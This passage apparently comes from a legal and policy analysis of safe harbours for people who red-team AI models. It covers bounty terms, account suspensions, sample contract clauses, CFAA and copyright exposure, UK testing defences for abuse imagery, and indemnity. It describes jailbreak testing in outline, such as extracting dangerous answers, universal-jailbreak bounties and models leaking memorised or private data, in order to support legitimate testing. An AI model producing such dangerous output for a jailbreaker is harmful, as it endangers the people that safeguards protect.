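A fixed publication date puts pressure on the company to act, but may expose users if the flaw is hard to repair. Waiting for the company to confirm the repair protects users, but lets a slow or embarrassed company delay the findings indefinitely. The schedule described earlier, with a default date and a capped extension, is a workable compromise. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, which many non-disclosure agreements would forbid.

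### Withdrawing protection afterwards

HackerOne says a company may not withdraw its promise after seeing an unwelcome report. Once protection applies to a piece of research, a later disagreement should not remove it. HackerOne makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, reasoning that research done in bad faith was never protected.

That exception makes it even more important who judges good faith. A company that is the sole judge can decide that the tester never qualified, so it doesn't need to withdraw anything.

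Anthropic may change its policy at any time, but the old version still covers flaws that researchers reported before the change. This rule doesn't clearly protect a researcher who finished testing before the change but hadn't yet reported a flaw. Testers would be better protected if the cut-off were the date of the test rather than the date of the report.

HackerOne's promises apply only while a programme is "active", which creates a similar problem if a company closes its programme during a study. But HackerOne makes withdrawal slightly harder for its customers, because only its staff can switch off the AI text once a company has switched it on.

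### Account protection

None of the five texts promises to keep a tester's account open. An exemption from the terms of use helps a little, because the company can no longer cite the exempted rule to justify a suspension. But an automated filter may suspend the account anyway, and a company can often close one without giving a reason.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders can't judge how common the suspensions were or whether they were justified. The artist whom Midjourney banned lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

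A promise not to sue would not have prevented those bans, or the suspensions by Baidu that hampered the *Masterkey* study.

Under the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict research for going against its interests. It would also offer independently reviewed access, an open appeals process, and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly suspended.

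Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to run a safe harbour. One is to let universities or non-profit bodies approve researchers in advance, issue them with traceable API keys and answer for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues recognise that, under this arrangement, a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

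The other way is to review suspensions afterwards. Researchers would register their names, API keys, research topics and dates before starting. If a filter flagged an account, the company would look for a registration and could suspend the account if it found none. Otherwise, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the prompts matched the registered topics and dates, and whether there was evidence that the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. An independent reviewer would ideally hear any appeal, within perhaps 30 days.

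This would suit a year-long university project, but a hired firm with a two-week testing window would lose the whole engagement waiting for the appeal. The first check could also exclude an independent artist like the one Midjourney banned, whose case was part of the argument for the proposal.

A hired tester can get a simpler protection, because the provider already knows who they are. Anthropic requires people in its bug bounty to register accounts with a HackerOne email address and to put their HackerOne name in every request. A provider could use similar labels to exempt test accounts from automatic suspension. This would be a small burden on the provider, and staff could still close an account by hand if its traffic became dangerous.

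Testers who work through HackerOne also risk losing their account on that platform. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the maker of an automated testing tool, describes new platform rules on the misuse of AI in reports. Testers who submit invented flaws or out-of-scope reports receive a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban. A company that adopts the safe harbour makes no promise about these penalties, because HackerOne imposes them.

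### A clause for an AI test

The version below is meant to accompany the DMCA clause given earlier and uses the same definitions. Schedule A lists the systems and test accounts, and Schedule D lists the tester's duties.

> (1) The Company authorises the Tests, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar laws. (2) The Company will not sue the Tester over the Tests or report the Tester to law enforcement, and will not ask anyone else to do so, unless the law requires a report. (3) The Company waives, for the Tests only, any term of use that would forbid them. (4) These promises apply if the Tester carries out the Tests to find or study a flaw, takes reasonable care to avoid harm, and follows Schedule D. They apply whether or not the Tester finds a flaw. An accidental breach does not end them if the Tester reports it within two business days of discovering it. (5) If the parties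 disagree about whether the Tester has met these conditions, the expert named in Schedule D will give an opinion within ten business days. The Company may pause the Tests in the meantime. Either party may still go to court. (6) A change to this clause applies only to Tests that begin after the Tester has agreed to it. (7) The Company will keep the accounts in Schedule A open during the Tests. If it suspends one, it will give its reasons within one business day and restore the account within two, unless the Tester has broken Schedule D or continued access would put people or systems at risk. (8) If anyone else brings a claim over the Tests, the Company will confirm in writing what it authorised, within five business days of the Tester's request.

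Paragraph 4 does not require the flaw to concern security or the outcome to be unintended, because the Statement of Work already lists the behaviours under test. The two-day rule for accidents gives the tester a reason to report them quickly. A company that handles medical or payment records may want a shorter period.

Paragraph 7 works only if the company that signs controls the accounts. If a bank's assistant uses OpenAI's API, the bank can keep the assistant's test logins open, but only OpenAI can promise not to suspend the API account. Paragraph 2 allows reports that the law requires, because a company may have to report some kinds of illegal material.

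### Whether bad actors could claim protection

Providers have reason to worry that fraudsters will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues rely on later review of a person's conduct to exclude such impostors. Longpre called the conditions "verifiable" and said they "do not protect malicious use".

Reviewing a tester's conduct afterwards works well in ordinary cases. Someone who gets a model to write a phishing email and sends it to pensioners has caused harm, reported nothing and broken the law, so the safe harbour doesn't apply. Checking is easier when the model is hosted, because the provider can compare the tester's report with its own record of the account's prompts.

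A good-faith condition works less well against someone who follows the rules selectively. A person might extract 50 dangerous answers, report one and quietly keep the rest. The logs would show all 50 requests, but not what the person meant to do with the answers. If the answers would help someone make a biological weapon, a finding of bad faith would come too late.

Providers already treat that subject separately. OpenAI runs a private programme that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of its biological-safety test questions. Vetting testers first is a reasonable exception for the few subjects where one answer could do irreversible damage. It would be excessive for tests of bias or bad financial advice, where a misused answer does little harm and anyone with an account can ask the same question.

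The objection is also stronger against account protection than against the promise not to sue. A fraudster who hides behind a false name has little fear of a lawsuit, so a company loses little deterrence by promising not to sue researchers. Suspending the account, however, interrupts the fraud. A company that fears abuse can therefore offer the legal promise widely and limit account protection to testers who have registered or signed a contract. Longpre and colleagues accepted that others might weigh the risks differently, and called for more empirical study of the effects.

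### Adoption and effects

The available figures are for the older security text. In May 2026, pwnkit counted 590 programmes visible to a researcher's HackerOne account, of which 171 (29%) had the Gold Standard flag. The flag was on 20 of the 21 programmes that pwnkit rated most suitable for automated tools.

The count is weak evidence, because pwnkit sells into this market and keeps its raw data private. Its page is also dated 6 May but describes a change of 11 May as already made. Nor does a flag prove that a company's own rules match the standard text, as Anthropic's closed programme shows. Even so, 29% seems low for a text that HackerOne describes as "widely adopted", especially since new programmes now receive it by default.

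There is no comparable count for the AI text. Anthropic, which HackerOne names as a customer, had not adopted it for its bug bounty, according to the programme's record of 7 May 2026. A Stanford HAI policy brief found in February 2025 that few companies actively protected outside AI research. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI, among the recommendations its AI text follows, but this doesn't show that companies have adopted those recommendations.

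Legal threats against researchers have continued. By July 2026 *Research Threats* listed 75 incidents, most of them about ordinary software. The list can't show whether safe harbours reduce the number of threats, because nobody knows how many researchers went unthreatened or never began their research. It does show that a company with a bounty programme may still sue a participant. Apple sued the security company Corellium for copyright infringement in 2019, although Corellium had taken part in Apple's invitation-only bounty programme.

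The evidence on whether the clauses change what testers do is still largely testimony. Researchers say that fear of suspension or a lawsuit affects which projects they choose, and a clear promise could plausibly reduce that fear. A better test would measure how the number and type of reports change after companies adopt the AI text, and compare this with the change at similar companies that have not adopted it. The comparison would have to allow for changes in rewards, since a company may raise its payments when it adopts a safe harbour. HackerOne holds much of the data for such a study.

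## What a contract between two parties cannot waive

A company that signs a DMCA waiver or a safe-harbour clause gives up only its own claims. Under the rule of privity of contract, an agreement imposes duties only on the parties who make it. They can agree to benefit an outsider, as the sample clauses do by protecting the tester's staff, but they cannot take away an outsider's rights.

The testing firm has to get the component owners' consent, but the bank's test affects many other outsiders, including prosecutors, authors whose work the model has memorised, and customers whose details it may reveal. If the test crosses a border, it also affects another country's authorities.

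### The Justice Department's policy

A company that declines to complain about a tester still cannot stop a prosecution. Its permission matters, though, because authorised access is not the crime that the CFAA describes. Testers risk prosecution when that permission is missing, incomplete or disputed, as it was in Iowa.

Since May 2022, Department of Justice policy has directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy's definition of such research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption. The person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users.

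Finding flaws to extort a device's owner does not qualify, whatever the person calls it. Before bringing any CFAA charge, a prosecutor must consult the department's computer crime section. If that section advises against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get the Deputy's approval.

These steps make a careless prosecution less likely, but they do not give a tester any rights. Krebs on Security (2022) reported legal experts' warnings that a defendant cannot use the policy as a defence in court. The policy has no effect on civil CFAA claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer-crime laws, or cover the criminal penalties in the DMCA. A later administration could replace it, as this policy replaced one from 2014.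 Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a test that is safe under today's policy could still be prosecuted if the policy changes.

Like the copyright exemption, the policy probably leaves out tests for bias. In late 2024 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne had pressed for guidance on how the policy applied to AI, but the department had issued none by January 2026, when CyberScoop covered the launch of HackerOne's AI safe harbour.

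These testers may get more help from another part of the policy, in which the Department of Justice told prosecutors that violating an access restriction in terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. The department directed them towards people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly entered part of a computer that was closed to them, such as other users' email. A bias tester who asks forbidden questions from their own account is far from fitting either description. A tester who obtains another customer's letters through the bank's assistant comes much closer, and would need to show that the work was security research.

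According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors look at whether the available evidence shows that the person did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. A statement of work that names the security flaws under investigation and is signed before the first prompt is good evidence of intent. A tester with no client can create similar evidence by writing a dated test plan.

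### Rights holders and people in the data

A model may reproduce text it memorised in training. Suppose a tester gets the bank's assistant to print eight newspaper articles in full and includes them in a published report. The bank and OpenAI have both promised not to sue, but their promises do not bind the newspaper. US copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the newspaper registered its copyrights in time, it could ask for up to $240,000 for the eight articles without proving wilfulness.

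The tester's fair-use argument is stronger if the report prints only two sentences from each article and gives the proportion that matched the original. The contract can require this, but it cannot determine whether the newspaper's claim succeeds.

People whose personal data a model reveals are also outside the contract. The bank can authorise a search of its document store, but it cannot waive its customers' rights under privacy law. Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, it requires a written contract between an organisation and any firm that handles personal data on its behalf. It also lets individuals complain to a regulator and claim compensation for harm. A clause making the testing firm responsible for every privacy claim would determine which party ultimately pays, but a customer could still bring a claim against the bank.

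The bank can prevent most of this by filling the test system with invented customers, but it cannot do the same for the model's training data, which might contain a real stranger's address. A tester who finds such an address can usually prove the flaw by recording that the model disclosed a home address, without keeping the address.

### Sexual images of children

Some output is unlawful to make or keep even if both parties to the contract agree. The clearest case is a sexual image of a child. Providers need to know whether their models will produce such images, but a tester who finds out by trying may commit a serious crime.

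Recent US case law gives testers little reassurance. Steven Anderegg allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion on a laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors charged him with producing, possessing and distributing such images, and with sending them to a minor. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Judge Lee (2026) explained in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. A 1990 decision allows states to punish possession of images of actual children even at home, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images depicted no actual child.

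A professional tester could rarely rely on that ruling. The charges of producing and distributing the images remained in place, and asking a model for an image may amount to producing one. The protection concerns a person's home, but a testing firm works in an office and stores results on rented servers. A tester also cannot be sure that a generated face is not a real person's. The ruling may also not last. Lee expressed concern about the lines the older cases drew, and Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

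Federal law gives a narrow defence to someone accused of possessing such material. It applies only if the person had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. The defence may protect a tester who receives one unexpectedly, but not a project measuring how often a model produces them, because the measurement requires repeated attempts.

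A provider cannot promise not to report a test that produces apparent child sexual abuse material, because US law requires online services to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The case against Anderegg began with such a report from Meta.

A safer test examines the safeguard without producing the image. The provider can switch off image generation, send requests only to the filter that screens them, and record whether the filter blocks each one. This tests the filter, but not what the model would do if a request got through. The parties should still take legal advice first, since the requests themselves could raise legal questions in some countries.

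Other kinds of output raise similar but smaller problems. US law restricts some information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, and export controls can apply when someone shows certain technical data to a foreign colleague. A private client cannot waive either restriction. Tests on these subjects should be run by government bodies or specialists who hold the necessary permissions.

### The UK's authorised testers

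The UK has no equivalent of the American protection for home possession. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two systems. In the UK, it is already illegal to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including those made with AI, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (May 2026).

The government accepted that this law obstructs safety testing. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested an AI for such output (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked. A speaker in the House of Lords also warned on 27 November 2025 that testers could face prosecution for images they created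 during a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The UK government's answer was a testing defence, which works more like a licence than a safe harbour. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) sets out the steps. The Secretary of State makes regulations creating the defence, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorises particular people or organisations to test. Parliament does not vote on each authorisation, so the government can add a tester quickly.

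An authorisation can carry conditions and a fee, and the government can suspend or withdraw it. The regulations may also make it an offence for an authorised tester to break the conditions, punishable by at most a fine. The state decides before the test who may do the work, whereas a safe harbour usually leaves the question of good faith until afterwards. Deciding beforehand is reasonable when the output itself causes harm.

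An earlier version of the bill covered only tests for child sexual abuse images. Hanson widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. This matters to people who test chatbots because UK law also punishes possession of material that advises on the sexual abuse of children. A saved transcript could be such material even if it contains no images.

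The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool built to generate these images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government says the offence targets people who adapt models for abuse and "will not criminalise AI developers". A tester who obtained one of those adapted models to study it could still possess an illegal tool. In the Scottish version of the offence, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides defences for the intelligence services, for the regulator Ofcom's online safety work, and for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety tester might try the last defence, but would have to prove it in a criminal trial.

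The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, supported authorised testing. In *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Greenberg quotes the charity's chief executive, Kerry Smith, as saying the change "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The headline was premature because an amendment to a bill does not authorise anyone to test.

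The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government, but under section 255 most of its provisions take effect only when ministers appoint a date. That summer, *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, explained that ministers had brought a first group of provisions into force and that others still depended on further regulations. The government's May factsheet described the testing defence as a power to permit "relevant organisations" to do this work, but did not name any. A firm should assume that it has no defence unless it has seen both the approved regulations and its own authorisation.

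### A test that crosses borders

A tester in London may send prompts to a bank in New York and a model in Virginia. British law then applies as well as US law, so US permission and US policy settle only part of the tester's legal position.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The Act can apply if either the tester or the target computer is in the UK. The basic offence carries up to two years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years for an unauthorised act if the person intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless as to whether the act will do so. The Act has no defence for good-faith research, and the US Justice Department's policy does not bind British prosecutors.

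British courts have also been more willing to treat an internal rule as a limit on access. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee in Florida who could open any customer's account on the company's system but had permission to work only on those assigned to her. The judges held that she had no authority to open the others, even though the system let her.

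Under the US Supreme Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, she might have had a good defence, although the justices left open whether a policy can close a gate. The difference matters to a tester who persuades the bank's assistant to reveal another customer's letters. The argument that the bank had opened the assistant to every customer is weaker in London than in the US, so the written permission should name the records the tester may reach. Even flawed permission can help a tester in London, because the prosecution must prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorised.

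Portugal went further in December 2025, when it added Article 8-A to its Cybercrime Law to exempt some security research from punishment. The researcher must aim only to find vulnerabilities and improve security through disclosure, seek no financial benefit beyond normal professional pay, and do no more than the work requires. The researcher must also report the flaw promptly to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity centre, and delete the data within ten days of the repair. The exemption does not cover methods such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing and social engineering.

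A firm testing from Lisbon could therefore have a statutory defence against prosecution in Portugal even if the provider never consented. But the exemption is again about security, so it offers little to a tester looking for bias. The deletion rule could conflict with the need to keep transcripts, and the duty to report to the national centre could conflict with a non-disclosure agreement. The contract needs to let the statute prevail on both points.

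The exemption also doesn't override other countries' laws, so the Lisbon firm may still break British law if it tests a computer in London. The parties should list where the testers will work and where each component runs, then check the law of each country. Moving a tester to another office for two weeks can be cheaper than getting advice on a third country's law.

### Indemnity, legal costs and insurance

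A contract cannot stop an outsider from suing, but it can specify who pays if one does. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs if a third party brings a claim. Some indemnities repay the tester only after a judgment, by which time a small firm may have run out of money. A duty to defend is better, because the client pays the lawyers as the case goes on.

Most clients will insist on a cap on what they pay. Suppose the bank agrees to pay up to $250,000, and the newspaper sues the testing firm over the eight articles. The firm's lawyers cost $180,000 and the case settles for $150,000, a total of $330,000. The bank covers the full amount only if legal costs don't count towards the cap.

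| | Legal costs count towards the cap | Legal costs are paid separately |
|---|---|---|
| Bank pays for lawyers | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Bank pays towards settlement | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Firm pays | $80,000 | $0 |
| Cap left for another claim | $0 | $100,000 |

In the first column, a strong defence uses up the money the firm needs for the settlement. If a customer then sues over leaked data, the firm pays for that case itself. The parties can avoid this by keeping legal costs outside the cap or by setting a separate cap for each claim. The bank will reasonably want something in return, such as the right to approve the lawyers and any settlement.

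Insurance can cover part of the shortfall. Suppose the firm has professional liability cover with a $25,000 deductible, the amount it must pay before the insurer contributes. If the policy covers the claim, the insurer pays the other $55,000 of the $80,000. The firm should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers AI red teaming, since a policy written for network testing may include nothing about claims over a model's output. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the firm needs to renew its cover for some years after the test.

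Neither arrangement works well against criminal charges, because nobody else can serve the tester's prison sentence and courts often refuse to enforce a promise to pay for deliberate crime. A client can still agree to fund a criminal defence, on condition that the tester repays the money if convicted of intentional wrongdoing. That promise would have helped the two testers in Iowa, who faced charges that prosecutors later dropped in full.

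Public policies rarely offer any of this. GitHub tells researchers that it "cannot in any way offer to defend, indemnify, or otherwise protect you" from a third party's action. It also warns that a court could order it to hand over information about a researcher's report despite its objections. GitHub's refusal is understandable because its policy is open to anyone, so an indemnity would expose it to unknown costs caused by people it has never met. The bank can price the risk because it is dealing with one testing firm, a fixed scope and a known period. An independent researcher who relies on a public policy should therefore budget for legal help or look for a university, employer or legal charity that will provide it.

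### Duties to stop and report

An indemnity pays after something has gone wrong, but the contract can also reduce the harm by specifying exactly when testers must stop. The clause below uses the same definitions as the earlier ones, with the bank as "the Client". Schedule E lists the forbidden material and the people to call.

> (1) If a third party brings a claim over Tests that followed this contract, the Client will pay the Tester's reasonable legal costs as they fall due, and any judgment or agreed settlement up to $250,000 for each claim. Legal costs do not count towards that limit. (2) The Client will also fund the defence of a criminal investigation or charge over those Tests. The Tester will repay this money if a court convicts it of intentional wrongdoing. (3) No Test may seek material listed in Schedule E. (4) If such material appears unexpectedly, the Tester will immediately stop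 that Test and call the lawyer named in Schedule E, and will not copy the material or send it to anyone except as the law requires. (5) If a Test reveals a real person's private data, the Tester will stop collecting it and tell the Client within 24 hours. (6) Nothing in this contract prevents a report to a public authority that the law requires or protects. (7) The Tester will keep insurance that covers the Tests for three years after the final report.

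Paragraph 4 departs from the usual practice of saving evidence because a tester who emails a screenshot of an illegal image to the client may commit a second offence and put the client at risk. The tester can still record the time, the model version and that a safeguard failed. The lawyer can then advise whether to report or delete the material, which depends on the country.

The 24-hour limit in paragraph 5 helps the client meet its own deadline under the GDPR, which normally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a reportable data breach to notify the regulator. A tester who waited until the final report to disclose a breach could leave customers exposed for weeks.

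### Proposals for protection by statute

Only legislation could give testers a defence that binds both prosecutors and outside claimants. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would have protected some research on social media, included a safe harbour that probably excluded generative AI services. In 2024, Klyman and colleagues proposed that Congress extend the safe harbour to those services.

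They also drafted an amendment to expand the Defense Department's AI bug bounty from security flaws to "unsafe model behaviors". The draft required the department's contracts to allow participation in the programme. This would have dealt with the problem of missing consent for the department's suppliers, but would not have given a general defence to anyone testing a commercial chatbot.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner backed the section 1201 exemption, which is narrower than a full statutory defence. Klyman and colleagues acknowledged that such an exemption would not be enough, since researchers could still face claims under the CFAA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy suggested using the renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cybersecurity threats. That could make it easier to warn other companies about a flaw,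 but it would not by itself authorise the test that found it.

Open opposition has come mainly from the trade groups and copyright owners who fought the section 1201 exemption. AI companies have been quieter. Klyman and colleagues reported that some supported the idea of a safe harbour, but that many legal departments were wary and several companies indicated they would not change their practices until the government compelled them. This is a good argument for a statute, because it suggests that voluntary promises will leave gaps.

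Klyman and colleagues were less convincing when they wrote that safety testing brings no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. Adversaries may find some of them, but a careless tester can still leak dangerous output or publish a working attack before the provider fixes the flaw. A statute would need conditions on storage and disclosure, like those in the Portuguese exemption. It would also need to cover flaws other than security flaws and specify whether it overrides state law and the provider's terms of use.

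The version of the platform bill that Klyman and colleagues wanted to amend lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will also lapse. Supporters would then have to find sponsors and start again.

The UK may move first on security research. In December 2025 its security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence under the Computer Misuse Act for people who find and report vulnerabilities. As Jarvis described it, the defence would protect a tester who finds a way into a bank's document store, but one who finds that the bank's AI assistant gives worse loan advice in one dialect would still depend on the contract.
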